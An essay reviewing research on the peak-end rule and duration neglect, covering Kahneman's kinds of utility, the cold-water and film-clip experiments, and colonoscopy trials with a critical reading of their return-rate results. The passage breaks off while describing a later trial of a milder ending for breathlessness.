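# The Peak-End Rule, Duration Neglect and the Manipulation of Remembered Experience

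## What people report about an experience and what they felt during it

When people rate an episode after it is over, such as a film clip or a medical procedure, their rating tends to fall close to the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and how they felt at the end. This is called the peak-end rule. Duration neglect is the finding that the length of the episode has little effect on the rating. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several co-authors described both in the 1990s, mostly from studies of short, unpleasant experiences. Together, the findings imply that a person can remember one episode more favorably than another that contained less pain.

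In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) begin with the question "How was it?", asked of a friend who has come back from the Bahamas or the dentist. People trust the answer almost as much as they trust an answer to "Does it hurt?" Kahneman and his co-authors doubt that they should. Unlike a patient who is asked "Does it hurt?" in the dentist's chair, the friend has to remember what the experience felt like and then combine those feelings into a single verdict, and can make mistakes at either step.

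It is hard to say how much goes wrong in the memory step. *Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) reviews studies in which patients rated a pain while they had it and again some time later. In most of those studies, the two ratings were roughly the same. The patients may have remembered the pain accurately, but they may instead have remembered the number they gave earlier or answered from general beliefs about how much such things hurt. In one study the review cites, women who had never given birth rated labor pain as high as women who had. Duration neglect seems to arise in the evaluation step. Most participants in the 1993 experiment could correctly say which of two painful trials had lasted longer, but they did not use that knowledge when they chose which one to repeat.

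### Four kinds of utility

Researchers use the word "utility" in several senses to distinguish what people felt during an experience from how they judge it afterwards. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it to mean pleasure and pain, while modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, revived Bentham's sense and divided it into narrower ones.

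**Moment utility** is how good or bad an experience feels at one instant. The 1997 paper calls it "instant utility". Researchers usually measure it by asking people to give a number or move a dial during the experience. The scale has a natural zero, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", with good feelings on one side and bad ones on the other. The 1997 paper answers the objection that private feelings can't be measured by pointing out that loudness and warmth are private too, and that psychologists have long measured both, with results that follow a similar pattern from one person to the next.

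**Total utility** is the sum of moment utility over the whole episode, so it depends on both intensity and duration. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure as a continuous curve, and total utility is the area under such a curve. People don't feel or report total utility, so an observer has to calculate it from a record of moment utility.

**Remembered utility** is the overall rating a person gives an episode afterwards. Researchers get it from retrospective reports, meaning any later statement or score that judges the episode as a whole.

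**Decision utility** is the value inferred from a person's choices, so if someone picks A over B, A has the higher decision utility. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin show how it can differ from what a person feels by describing a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock. He has forgotten the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and an economist couldn't tell from his choices that one of them hurts him.

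People without amnesia also choose by what they remember. According to Read and Loewenstein, remembered utility shapes what a person expects from a similar experience in the future, and that expectation shapes the choice. Errors in memory therefore affect decisions. In a lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, Kahneman said that remembered utility is the only thing people can learn to maximize from personal experience. Consistent with this, Wirtz and colleagues found that the enjoyment people recalled from a vacation predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, while the enjoyment they had recorded during the trip did not.

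### Temporal monotonicity, and why total utility is a sum

Temporal monotonicity is the principle that adding painful moments to an episode can only make it worse, and that adding pleasant ones can only make it better. It sounds too obvious to need a proof, but Kahneman and colleagues gave one in 1997, and the proof is useful because it isolates what a memory-based rating gets wrong. It needs two premises:

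1. Adding a neutral stretch, in which the person feels neither good nor bad, leaves the total utility of an episode unchanged.
2. Raising moment utility at any point never lowers the total.

Adding ten minutes of mild pain to a painful procedure cannot make it better. By the first premise, adding ten neutral minutes would leave the procedure exactly as bad as before. By the second premise, making those minutes mildly painful instead of neutral cannot improve it. The same reasoning shows that adding pleasant minutes to an experience cannot make it worse.

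The first premise distinguishes a sum from an average. Suppose a patient feels pain at level 8 for ten minutes and then rests without pain for another ten. The sum stays at 80, but the average drops from 8 to 4, even though the rest did not make the procedure any less painful. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) defines a person's happiness over a period as the average utility across it, but holds that single episodes call for the sum. The two approaches are consistent as long as the periods being compared are equally long, because the sum and the average then rank them the same way.

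A third premise extends the proof from temporal monotonicity to a full formula. The premise is that if one stretch of an episode is better than another, swapping it in improves the whole, whatever comes before and after. Together, the three premises imply that total utility ranks episodes by the sum of moment utility over time, after the raw ratings are suitably rescaled with zero kept at zero. If equal steps on the rating scale already represent equal differences in feeling, the ratings can be summed without rescaling. In either case, the order of the moments doesn't affect the total.

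The claim that order does not affect the total has drawn objections. The economist Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives the example of a man who plays football and then has a beer. The game is worth 6 to him and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer is worth 5 and running on a full stomach is worth −3, for a total of 2. The totals differ because the order of events changes how each one feels, which nobody in this debate denies. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, make the same point with a tennis game before or after a rich lunch. They claim only that rearranging the feelings, once recorded, does not change their sum.

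Mitrouchev's objection to giving all moments equal weight is stronger, because a person may have reasons to care more about evenings at home than about mornings at work. Temporal monotonicity still holds, since someone who counted every evening hour double would have to agree that an extra hour of pain makes things worse. It also does not depend on the disputed third premise. The 1997 paper "Back to Bentham? Explorations of Experienced Utility" limits its theory to cases in which someone has already judged, on separate grounds, that pleasure and pain are what matter about the outcome.

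### The peak-end formula

The formula for remembered utility is very simple:

remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2

Here "peak" is the moment utility at the most intense point and "end" is the moment utility at or near the finish. The rule summarizes data, and its details vary a little between papers. Some use a weighted average instead of a plain one, and Kahneman and Riis allow that the ending alone may sometimes be enough. The psychological idea behind the rule is that people evaluate an episode through a representative moment, a collage that the peak and the end dominate and that leaves out the episode's length.

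A short series of pain ratings shows the difference from total utility. Suppose a patient rates pain every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst, and each rating stands for the five minutes around it. The first two series below come from the 1993 paper by Kahneman and colleagues, and the other three are variations on them.

| Pain ratings | Length | Total pain (rating × minutes) | Plain average | Peak-end score |
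|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 min | 75 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 20 min | 95 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-5-8-0 | 20 min | 75 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 8-5-2 | 15 min | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 2-2-5-5-8-8 | 30 min | 150 | 5 | 8 |

The second patient has the same pain as the first, followed by five more minutes of moderate pain. Total pain rises from 75 to 95, yet the peak-end score improves from 8 to 6, and the plain average improves slightly. Neither average satisfies the premise about neutral stretches, so neither can guarantee temporal monotonicity. People who read the two series as another person's discomfort ratings judged the longer one much less aversive, as the peak-end formula predicts. In the 1993 experiment, which used real pain, most participants chose to repeat a long immersion of one hand in cold water over a shorter one with a worse ending.

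In the third series, the extra five minutes are free of pain. Total pain stays at 75 while the peak-end score falls to 4, so the score depends on whether the patient thinks of those minutes as part of the procedure. The fourth series reverses the order of the pain levels, which leaves total pain unchanged but lowers the score from 8 to 5. In the last series, every level of pain lasts twice as long. Total pain doubles but the peak-end score stays the same, which is a pure case of duration neglect.

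### Two selves

Kahneman and Riis distinguish two selves that evaluate an episode differently. The experiencing self lives through its moments, which last up to about three seconds each. A waking day has some 20,000 of them, and nearly all are forgotten. The remembering self judges the episode from memory and makes the choices. In their example, a music lover listens with delight to a long symphony on a disk with a scratch near the end, then complains that the dreadful noise "ruined the whole experience". Kahneman and Riis answer that it ruined only the memory, since the listener had already had half an hour of pleasure.

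"Experiencing self" and "remembering self" are names for two measurements of the same person. The first is a record of moment utility, and the second is a retrospective report. The argument doesn't require them to correspond to separate parts of the brain. The measurements can also overlap. If the listener is still annoyed about the scratch a week later, the annoyance is itself a bad moment and belongs in the moment-by-moment record of that week. Kahneman and colleagues allowed for this in their 1997 paper by treating a safari and the later slide shows and storytelling as one extended outcome. Which measurement should determine how well someone's life is going is an ethical question.

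### Proxies and optimizers

A proxy is a measured score that stands in for the thing one cares about. The representative moment is a proxy within a person's own judgment, where the peak and the end stand in for the whole experience. Organizations add a second proxy. A hospital that wants its patients to suffer less can't easily record every minute of every procedure, so it asks patients afterwards how the procedure went and treats their answers as a measure of suffering.

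This works tolerably well while the hospital only reads the scores, but problems start when it acts on them. An optimizer is any process that keeps whatever changes raise a chosen score, such as a manager comparing two versions of a service or a program testing thousands of variants of a web page. Suppose the hospital tries the first two procedures in the table and keeps the one that patients rate better. If their ratings follow the peak-end formula, it will keep the one with more pain. Suppose it then finds a way to do the half-hour procedure in the last row in fifteen minutes. This halves the pain but leaves the rating unchanged, so a process that uses only ratings would not favor the improvement. All of this can happen even if nobody intends to deceive anyone or has heard of the peak-end rule.

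Many of the scores that organizations collect are retrospective reports in this sense. A guest fills in a hotel's survey after checking out, and a customer usually gives one star rating for a whole meal or ride once it is over. These answers pass through the same two steps as the friend's answer about the Bahamas. It is unclear whether they follow the peak-end formula as closely as ratings of a painful procedure do. Kahneman and colleagues warned in 1997 that their evidence came from brief episodes in which people were passive and the feelings were either all pleasant or all unpleasant.

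Life-satisfaction scores are even further removed from the moments they summarize. Kahneman and Riis note that answering "How happy are you these days?" requires people to retrieve, combine and judge many memories, and that "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole?" calls for a judgment even more remote from feeling. In a study they report, 1,018 working women in Texas rated their lives overall and described, episode by episode, how they had felt the previous day. The two measures correlated at 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with average enjoyment over the day.

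## The laboratory experiments on peaks, endings and duration

*Experiences extended across time* (Varey and Kahneman, 1992) reported the earliest demonstration of duration neglect. Participants judged how bad other people's unpleasant experiences had been as a whole, without undergoing them. They saw each experience as a list of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10. They were told that someone had made these ratings every five minutes during an experience such as a loud drilling noise, and had recovered as soon as it ended.

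The lists covered between 15 and 35 minutes, and the researchers varied length separately from intensity. Both 2-5-8 and 2-3-4-5-6-7-8 climb steadily from 2 to 8, but the second lasts more than twice as long and its numbers add up to 35 instead of 15. Someone who cared about total discomfort would call the second much worse. The participants gave length very little weight, and they judged 2-5-8-4 less bad than 2-5-8. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) reanalyzed the published data in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* and found that the peak and the final number together accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgments, while length accounted for only another 3%.

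Forgetting cannot explain this result, because participants could see the numbers the whole time. The list format may explain part of it. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) repeated the task and also found that length hardly mattered. The average judgment rose only from 45 to 48 on a 100-point scale as the episodes went from 15 to 35 minutes. But a plain average of all the numbers described most individual participants better than the peak-end formula did, and duration neglect disappeared when the researchers drew the same ratings as bar charts on a fixed time axis. Studying how people judge their own experiences requires participants who lived through them.

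### Film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students at Berkeley a series of short films and analyzed the responses to twelve of them. Six were pleasant, such as one of a puppy playing with a flower, and six were horrible, such as a medical film of an amputation. None had a plot, so the researchers could cut a film to about a third of its length without changing what it showed. Each student saw half of the films in the long version and the other half in the short one. While watching, the students moved a slider between −7 and +7 to show how they felt. After each film, they marked a 100-millimeter line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

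| Clips | Average length | Peak feeling | Feeling at the end | Overall rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, short | 36.5 s | 3.05 | 2.61 | 49.7 (pleasure) |
| Pleasant, long | 110.5 s | 3.74 | 2.30 | 52.9 (pleasure) |
| Unpleasant, short | 28.8 s | −3.33 | −2.96 | 55.2 (discomfort) |
| Unpleasant, long | 84.2 s | −4.60 | −4.00 | 65.3 (discomfort) |

Tripling the length of the pleasant clips made almost no difference to how much pleasure people reported overall. Two clips were rated lower in the long version. The rating for waves breaking on a beach fell from 51 to 45, although students who watched the long version reported positive feelings until the end. This goes against temporal monotonicity, but only 16 students saw each version, so a drop of that size in one clip doesn't prove much.

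The longer unpleasant clips did get worse ratings. Fredrickson and Kahneman argue that this is compatible with duration neglect, because the slider showed people feeling worse as an unpleasant clip went on. They claim that length has little effect on the overall rating beyond its effect on the moments themselves. To test this, they correlated length with each student's overall ratings while holding the peak and the end constant. The correlation fell from 0.25 to −0.02 for the unpleasant clips and from 0.13 to 0.06 for the pleasant ones. They warned against reading too much into these figures, because each student rated only six clips of each kind, and because a longer clip has more chances to produce an extreme moment, so holding the peak constant also removes some of the effect of length.

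The films are much weaker evidence about endings. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted the overall ratings slightly better than the peak and end combined, and the end added nothing detectable once the peak was known. Peak and end ratings were nearly the same in most of these clips (they correlated at 0.91), so the experiment could hardly have separated their effects. For the pleasant clips, peak and end each helped predict the overall ratings.

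A second experiment addressed the concerns that moving a slider in the first experiment might have drawn attention to particular moments, and that people might have judged the films differently if they had not known a rating was coming. In the second experiment, 96 students watched the clips without a slider. Afterwards they ranked the clips for a future videotape, choosing those that would make the unpleasant tape as bearable as possible for most viewers and the pleasant tape as enjoyable as possible. Half knew about the ranking task before they watched, while the other half found out afterwards and had to rely on memory.

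Length again had little influence. For the unpleasant clips, its correlation with the rankings was 0.24 among students who knew about the task and 0.12 among those who did not, a difference that could well be due to chance. Fredrickson and Kahneman's explanation is that impatience for a film to end fades from memory faster than the images do. When people ranked the pleasant clips from memory, the puppy film moved up and the waves moved down. The researchers suspect that people were partly judging the idea of a puppy, which is more appealing than the idea of a beach, regardless of how pleasant the films were to watch.

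The behavioral economists Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein doubted that the ranking task showed anything about choice, and debated it with Kahneman in a joint article (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*). They thought the students might have ignored length because they expected the researchers to set the length of each clip in the final tape. Kahneman called that interpretation strained, since the students did not know that the clips existed in more than one version. His argument seems stronger. Still, the students were ranking films for other people to watch, which differs from choosing what to experience themselves.

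### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman and colleagues paid 32 male students $10 each for an hour-long session and told them, as a cover story, that the study was about whether the left and right hands feel discomfort differently. Each student expected to put a hand in cold water three times.

In the short trial, the student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump warmed the water to about 15 °C. That is still unpleasant, though most people feel the difference. The researchers varied which trial came first and which hand went with which trial, and gave no hint that the trials would differ. Throughout, the student turned a dial to report his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

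After both trials, the students chose which one to repeat. Of the 32, 22 chose the long one, which nobody trying to minimize their pain would have done. As the peak-end rule predicts, the long trial was more popular among students who felt clear relief during the extra half minute. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in that time, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the short trial and five the long one.

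The paper's averages allow a rough check of the formula, assuming that discomfort peaked at the 60-second mark in both trials. At that point, discomfort averaged 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one.

- For the short trial, peak and end are then both about 8.4, so the peak-end score is 8.4.
- For the long trial, discomfort fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds, which puts the end at about 5.7. The peak-end score is (8.34 + 5.69) / 2, or about 7.0.

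The formula therefore predicts that students will remember the long trial as milder. This prediction is approximate, because some students may have reached their worst moment earlier, and the averages combine students who felt clear relief with students who felt none. Total discomfort, however, was greater in the long trial. If the ratings fell steadily, the extra half minute added around 210 points (rating × seconds) to the first minute's total of at most about 500.

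The students' other answers suggest that they preferred the long trial because they misremembered how bad it had been. On average, they said it had caused less discomfort overall and had been easier to cope with. Both answers have to be wrong, because the long trial contained everything in the short one and more. They judged length more accurately, with 17 of the 32 students remembering that the long trial had lasted longer, while nine saw no difference and six thought it had been shorter. After comparing the two durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students' choice of trial correlated at 0.80 with their comparison of overall discomfort and at only 0.16 with their comparison of length.

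That weak correlation is better evidence of duration neglect than the choice itself. Kahneman, Ariely and Loewenstein agreed in their joint article that picking the longer trial does not prove that people ignore length. In the figures above, the long trial has a peak-end score about 1.4 points lower and lasts 30 seconds longer. A student who disliked longer trials would still choose the long one unless he counted each extra second as more than about 0.05 points worse, or nearly 3 points per minute. He could therefore care a fair amount about duration but care more about the ending.

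The sample was small, and the result was only just statistically significant. The researchers also worried that the dial might be making the worst and final moments stand out, so they repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Across both groups, 46 of 69 chose the long trial, and coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in a hundred. So the preference is probably real, at least for people like these.

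It is less clear that the ending produced the preference for the long trial. That trial ended better, but it also improved over time, and Kahneman and colleagues cite other work in which the speed of an improvement affects how people evaluate an experience. Adding a milder stretch also lowers the average discomfort. The choice between the two trials does not show which explanation is right, and *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found that the average predicts ratings about as well as the peak-end rule does.

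Kahneman and colleagues did not think that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would turn down a dry towel in order to stay in while it slowly warmed. They did not test this, but it seems right. The students preferred the long trial when choosing between two trials they remembered. The researchers also expected duration to matter when an experience lasts much longer or shorter than people expect, and suspected that the opening moments sometimes dominate the memory. They still called the choice of the long trial a mistake, because nothing the students said pointed to any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. They concluded that the students had relied on their memories of the trials and had not accepted the extra pain for the sake of a better memory.

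### Unpleasant sounds and small pleasures

Schreiber and Kahneman (2000), in *Determinants of the remembered utility of aversive sounds*, used unpleasant noises of varying loudness and length instead of cold water. They again found people choosing an option that contained more discomfort than the alternative, but people did not entirely neglect length. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2002) describes this pattern in several experiments where each participant judged many combinations of length and intensity. Longer episodes got slightly worse ratings, and the penalty for extra length was about the same whether the episode was mild or severe.

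A constant penalty for extra length is odd because a longer harsh noise should add more annoyance than a longer faint one. Suppose a harsh noise causes 8 points of annoyance per second and a faint one causes 2. Going from 10 to 20 seconds adds 80 points for the harsh noise and only 20 for the faint one, so extra length should count four times as much when the noise is harsh. Kahneman suggests that people start from an overall impression that leaves out length, then remember that length ought to matter and adjust their answer by a small, roughly fixed amount. He adds that hearing many sounds of different lengths makes it obvious that the experimenter cares about length, so these experiments make people more sensitive to duration than they are in ordinary life, where they usually evaluate one event at a time.

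If people also judge pleasures by something like an average, adding a mild pleasure to a strong one should lower their opinion of the whole. Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008) tested this in *Evaluations of pleasurable experiences*. Children trick-or-treating at Halloween were happier if they got a chocolate bar than if they got the same bar followed by a piece of bubblegum. Undergraduates who received a highly rated DVD were likewise more satisfied than those who received a highly rated one and then an average one.

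This result has not held up well. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, calculated that both of the original experiments were too small to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They ran three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 and found little sign of the effect in any age group. In the first, people who got only a Mars bar rated their satisfaction at 5.72 out of 7, and people who got a Mars bar and then a lollipop rated it at 5.76.

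How much this matters for the peak-end rule is debatable. Mah and Bernstein point out that receiving two small gifts takes almost no time, so there is hardly any duration to neglect, and that the children in the candy experiments gave their ratings immediately, without eating anything. They also list positive evidence from other settings. In one study, people read about a fictitious life that ended at a high point, and judged it more desirable than the same life with five further years that were pleasant but less happy. Other studies, on vacations and enjoyable meals, found little or no effect. The laboratory evidence that a weaker ending spoils a pleasant experience is less consistent than the evidence that a milder ending improves a painful one.

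### Judgment by representative moments

People can know that one episode lasted longer than another and still ignore this when they judge them. To explain this, Fredrickson and Kahneman propose that memory stores an experience as a few snapshots rather than as a film. Replaying a film would give each part of an episode a weight in proportion to its length, but snapshots don't record duration. On their account, people evaluate an episode by averaging the feelings attached to a few salient moments and give most other moments no weight. Kahneman developed the idea in a later chapter, *Evaluation by Moments*, which starts from the observation that people spontaneously score events as good or bad and store the scores.

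In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman treats this as one case of what he calls a prototype heuristic. When people think about a collection of similar things, a typical member comes to mind easily and the total does not. When asked about the total, they answer about the typical member instead, usually without noticing. The heuristic predicts two kinds of error.

If people judge a collection by a representative member, making the collection bigger should have little effect on their judgment. In a study that Kahneman cites, households said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Presumably each group pictured much the same bird. Duration neglect would be the same error, in which people judge an experience by its representative moments and neglect how long it lasted.

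Kahneman considers violations of monotonicity, in which adding something bad makes the whole seem better, stronger evidence than complete neglect of size, because complete neglect is easily disrupted. Most educated people will say that longer pain is worse, and a study with enough participants will pick up a small effect of length even if only a few act on that belief. The cold-water choice still violates temporal monotonicity, however many of the students gave length some weight.

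Fredrickson and Kahneman attribute duration neglect to attention, and their account does not require people to forget how long an episode lasted. Their students estimated that the long clips had lasted about twice as long as the short ones. This was less than the true ratio, but it shows that they had a rough idea of the lengths, which did not come to mind when they judged how the films had felt. It follows that drawing attention to length should make people take it into account, and Kahneman, Ariely and Loewenstein all accept that it does.

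The last moment seems to be one of the snapshots because people take it to be the ending, rather than because it is the most recent. In an experiment that Fredrickson reported in 1991, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Some believed they were meeting only that day, and others believed they would meet again on another day. Feelings during the final conversation closely matched the overall impression of the relationship among those who thought it was over, but not among those who expected to meet again, even though the conversation was equally recent for both groups.

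Meaning can also matter more than the peak. In simulated queues, Carmon and Kahneman found that people who joined an unusually short line felt good for quite a while, apparently because they hoped to finish quickly. When they lost that hope, their mood turned sharply negative, and their overall ratings reflected only the disappointment. The peak-end formula works best for the episodes in the early experiments, which had one kind of feeling throughout and no story. In the joint article, Kahneman, Ariely and Loewenstein agree that the most important feature of many experiences may be whatever gave them meaning, such as a marriage proposal during a trip.

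Kahneman disagrees with Ariely and Loewenstein about whether leaving length out of a memory is an error. Ariely and Loewenstein think it is usually sensible. Someone who remembers a bus as cramped and noisy can apply that memory to a ride of twenty minutes or of six hours. If the memory included the length of the last ride, they would have to remove it before using the memory. Ariely and Loewenstein think neglecting duration leads to bad choices only when people do not know how long the next episode will last, cannot control its length, and can expect it to last about as long as the previous one, a combination they consider rare. The cold-water experiment comes close to it, because participants were offered an exact repeat of one trial or the other, with no mention of how long either had lasted. Kahneman thinks such situations are common, because people often choose by asking themselves which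 of two things they liked better, and their answer does not include how long each one lasted.

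## The colonoscopy studies and later clinical trials

The Toronto physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman wanted to know whether patients judge real medical procedures the way students had judged a minute or so of discomfort in the cold-water experiment. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), they followed 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, in which shock waves break up kidney stones. The patients reported their pain every minute during the procedure and judged the total amount afterwards.

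Patients' judgments depended strongly on the worst moment and on the last three minutes. In a 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues reported that the average of peak and end pain correlated at 0.67 with the total pain that colonoscopy patients remembered, while the length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03. The procedures varied enough in length for an effect to show, averaging 23 minutes with a standard deviation of 13. The peak-end average accounts for about 45% of the variation in remembered pain between patients. The rest may partly reflect differences in how people use a ten-point scale.

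The patients also ranked the colonoscopy against other unpleasant experiences, such as stubbing a toe, and said whether they would rather repeat it or have a barium enema (an X-ray examination of the bowel). Peak and end pain predicted these answers too, and the length of the procedure again did not. The pattern held for both procedures, even though colonoscopy tended to hurt more near the start and lithotripsy more near the end.

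Asking for a rating every minute could have made certain moments stand out, as the slider and the dial could have in the laboratory. The researchers therefore did not ask 53 of the patients for ratings during the procedure and had an observer estimate their discomfort instead. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with what these patients later reported, so the live ratings probably did not create the effect. The doctors also seemed to neglect duration. Their judgments of whether a patient should have had more anesthetic correlated at only 0.05 with the length of the procedure, although intensity is arguably the right basis for choosing a dose.

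### The randomized trial

The 1996 study did not control how long a procedure lasted or how it ended, so the correlations could reflect other differences between patients. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 outpatients who needed a colonoscopy to a standard or modified ending. For 337 of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, without suction, inflation or extra anesthetic. The other 345 had the standard procedure.

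The staff opened the envelope with a patient's assignment only after inserting the colonoscope as far as it would go, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. After opening it, they stayed in position and behaved as usual, and nobody told the patients which version they were having. During the procedure, patients moved a marker on a screen between "no pain" and "extreme pain", and a computer converted its position to a score from 0 to 10. When any sedatives and painkillers had worn off, patients marked a 10-centimeter line to rate their total discomfort and ranked the colonoscopy against seven other unpleasant experiences.

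| Average for each group | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first 3 minutes (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Pain in the middle 3 minutes | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the final 3 minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration | 26.8 min | 27.6 min |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

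The extended group had a milder ending and remembered less discomfort (4.4 versus 4.9, P = 0.006). This group happened to include more men, who reported less pain than women on average, but adjusting for sex and other characteristics did not change the gap. Because the trial was randomized and the patients did not know their group, this is good evidence that a milder ending makes patients remember a painful procedure as less uncomfortable.

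The half-point improvement was modest, at about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual ratings (about 2.5). The difference was easier to see in the share of patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, which was 14.0% in the standard group and 8.3% in the extended group.

### Did the extended group have more pain?

In 1997, Kahneman and colleagues presented the trial as a test of temporal monotonicity. They argued that the added time was mildly uncomfortable and that patients would certainly have preferred to have the instrument out. If so, the extended group experienced more pain but remembered less pain.

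The trial's figures do not clearly show that the extended group had more total pain. Average pain multiplied by duration comes to about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended group. Although doctors could add up to three minutes, the extended procedures were only 0.8 minutes longer on average. Durations varied so much between patients that chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

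The added pain was probably too small to detect. Three full minutes at the extended group's final pain level of 1.7 would add about 5 points to a total near 100. In the cold-water experiment, the extra half minute added at least 40% to the total discomfort. Patients in the extended group probably still suffered slightly more than they would have if the doctor had removed the instrument at once. But the trial is much better evidence about the effect of a milder ending than about people preferring more pain to less.

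### Peak and end, or the average?

The trial also gives some reason to doubt that patients judged the procedure by its peak and end. Redelmeier and colleagues correlated the remembered discomfort with several features of the live ratings:

- average pain: 0.56
- peak pain: 0.44
- pain in the middle three minutes: 0.40
- pain in the final three minutes: 0.33
- pain in the first three minutes: 0.32
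- duration: 0.10

Average pain was the best predictor, and the same was true for the rankings. This comparison slightly disadvantages the peak-end rule, which uses the two moments together, but the correlations put a rough ceiling on how well the combination could do. If peak and final pain were unrelated, their best weighted combination would correlate with memory at √(0.44² + 0.33²), or 0.55. Patients with a higher peak probably also tended to have more pain at the end, in which case the two measures overlap and the combination would do worse than that. Average pain therefore did at least as well as peak and end pain together.

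The group averages, however, slightly favor the peak-end score over average pain as a predictor of remembered discomfort. From the standard to the extended group, the peak-end score fell from 5.3 to about 4.9 and average pain fell from 3.7 to 3.5. Remembered discomfort fell by 0.5, which is closer to the change in the peak-end score. But a rough 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which includes both changes. Because the intervention lowered both final and average pain, it could not separate their effects.

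The evidence for duration neglect is clearer. Average pain was unrelated to the length of the procedure, so longer procedures generally involved more total pain, yet patients hardly remembered them as worse. Almost nine in ten patients received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but duration was also a poor predictor of how patients remembered the procedure among those who received no drugs. It correlated at 0.01 with their discomfort ratings and 0.12 with their rankings.

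### Whether patients came back

Redelmeier and colleagues hoped that a less unpleasant memory would make people more willing to have another colonoscopy, which can catch bowel cancer early. Their main planned analysis compared how many patients in each group returned, and they sized the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change. They used Ontario's medical billing records, which would show a repeat colonoscopy anywhere in the province, and followed patients for a median of 5.3 years.

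In the extended group, 53% returned, compared with 48% in the standard group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P > 0.20). The odds of returning were 18% higher after the extended procedure (95% confidence interval, 13% lower to 59% higher).

People usually cite an odds ratio of 1.41 (P = 0.038), which means that the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group. The ratio reaches 1.41 only after adjustment for whether the patient had had a colonoscopy before, the reason for the current one, and whether the doctor found anything abnormal. All three strongly predicted who would return, and by chance the standard group had more of the likely returners. For example, 47% of the standard group had had a previous colonoscopy, compared with 41% of the extended group.

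Adjusting for such imbalances is reasonable, and it unsurprisingly raised the estimate. But the researchers selected the three factors by stepwise regression, which keeps whichever variables predict best in the data at hand. The confidence interval for the adjusted increase, 2% to 96%, also only just excludes no effect. I think this is at most weak evidence of an increase.

The effect may be concentrated in people who were otherwise unlikely to return. Among the 426 patients with at most one of the three predictors, 43% returned after the extended procedure and 32% after the standard one (P = 0.023), or about one more return for every nine patients treated. Among the other 256, 72% and 71% returned. This is plausible, because a slightly better memory can't do much for someone who would return anyway. But the researchers defined these subgroups with predictors they had found in the same data,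 so another trial would need to confirm the result.

Judging by the trial's own data, the effect on returns should be small. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the best, a difference of 19 percentage points over seven steps, or a little under 3 points per step. The extended procedure improved the average ranking by half a step. If the relationship is roughly linear and memory drives it, returns should rise by only one or two percentage points, which a trial of this size could not reliably detect. The billing records also can't show who needed another colonoscopy, as Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge.

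Later papers often report without qualification that return rates rose. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, writes that return rates were "significantly higher" after the prolonged procedure. He uses this to argue that prolonging procedures benefits patients, although he objects to doing it without telling them. Elmberg and Ekström (2020), in *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, write that adding three minutes to a colonoscopy made patients more willing to have similar procedures. The abstract of *Memories of colonoscopy* may be partly responsible, because it calls the return rates "slightly higher" and gives the adjusted odds ratio but not the rates themselves, 53% and 48%.

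### Later trials of a milder ending

Elmberg and Ekström tested the idea on breathlessness. Their 92 participants, most of them at a Swedish hospital because of suspected heart disease, pedaled an exercise bike against increasing resistance until their symptoms made them stop. Half of them, chosen at random, then pedaled for two more minutes at about half the peak load, or less if they could not manage that.

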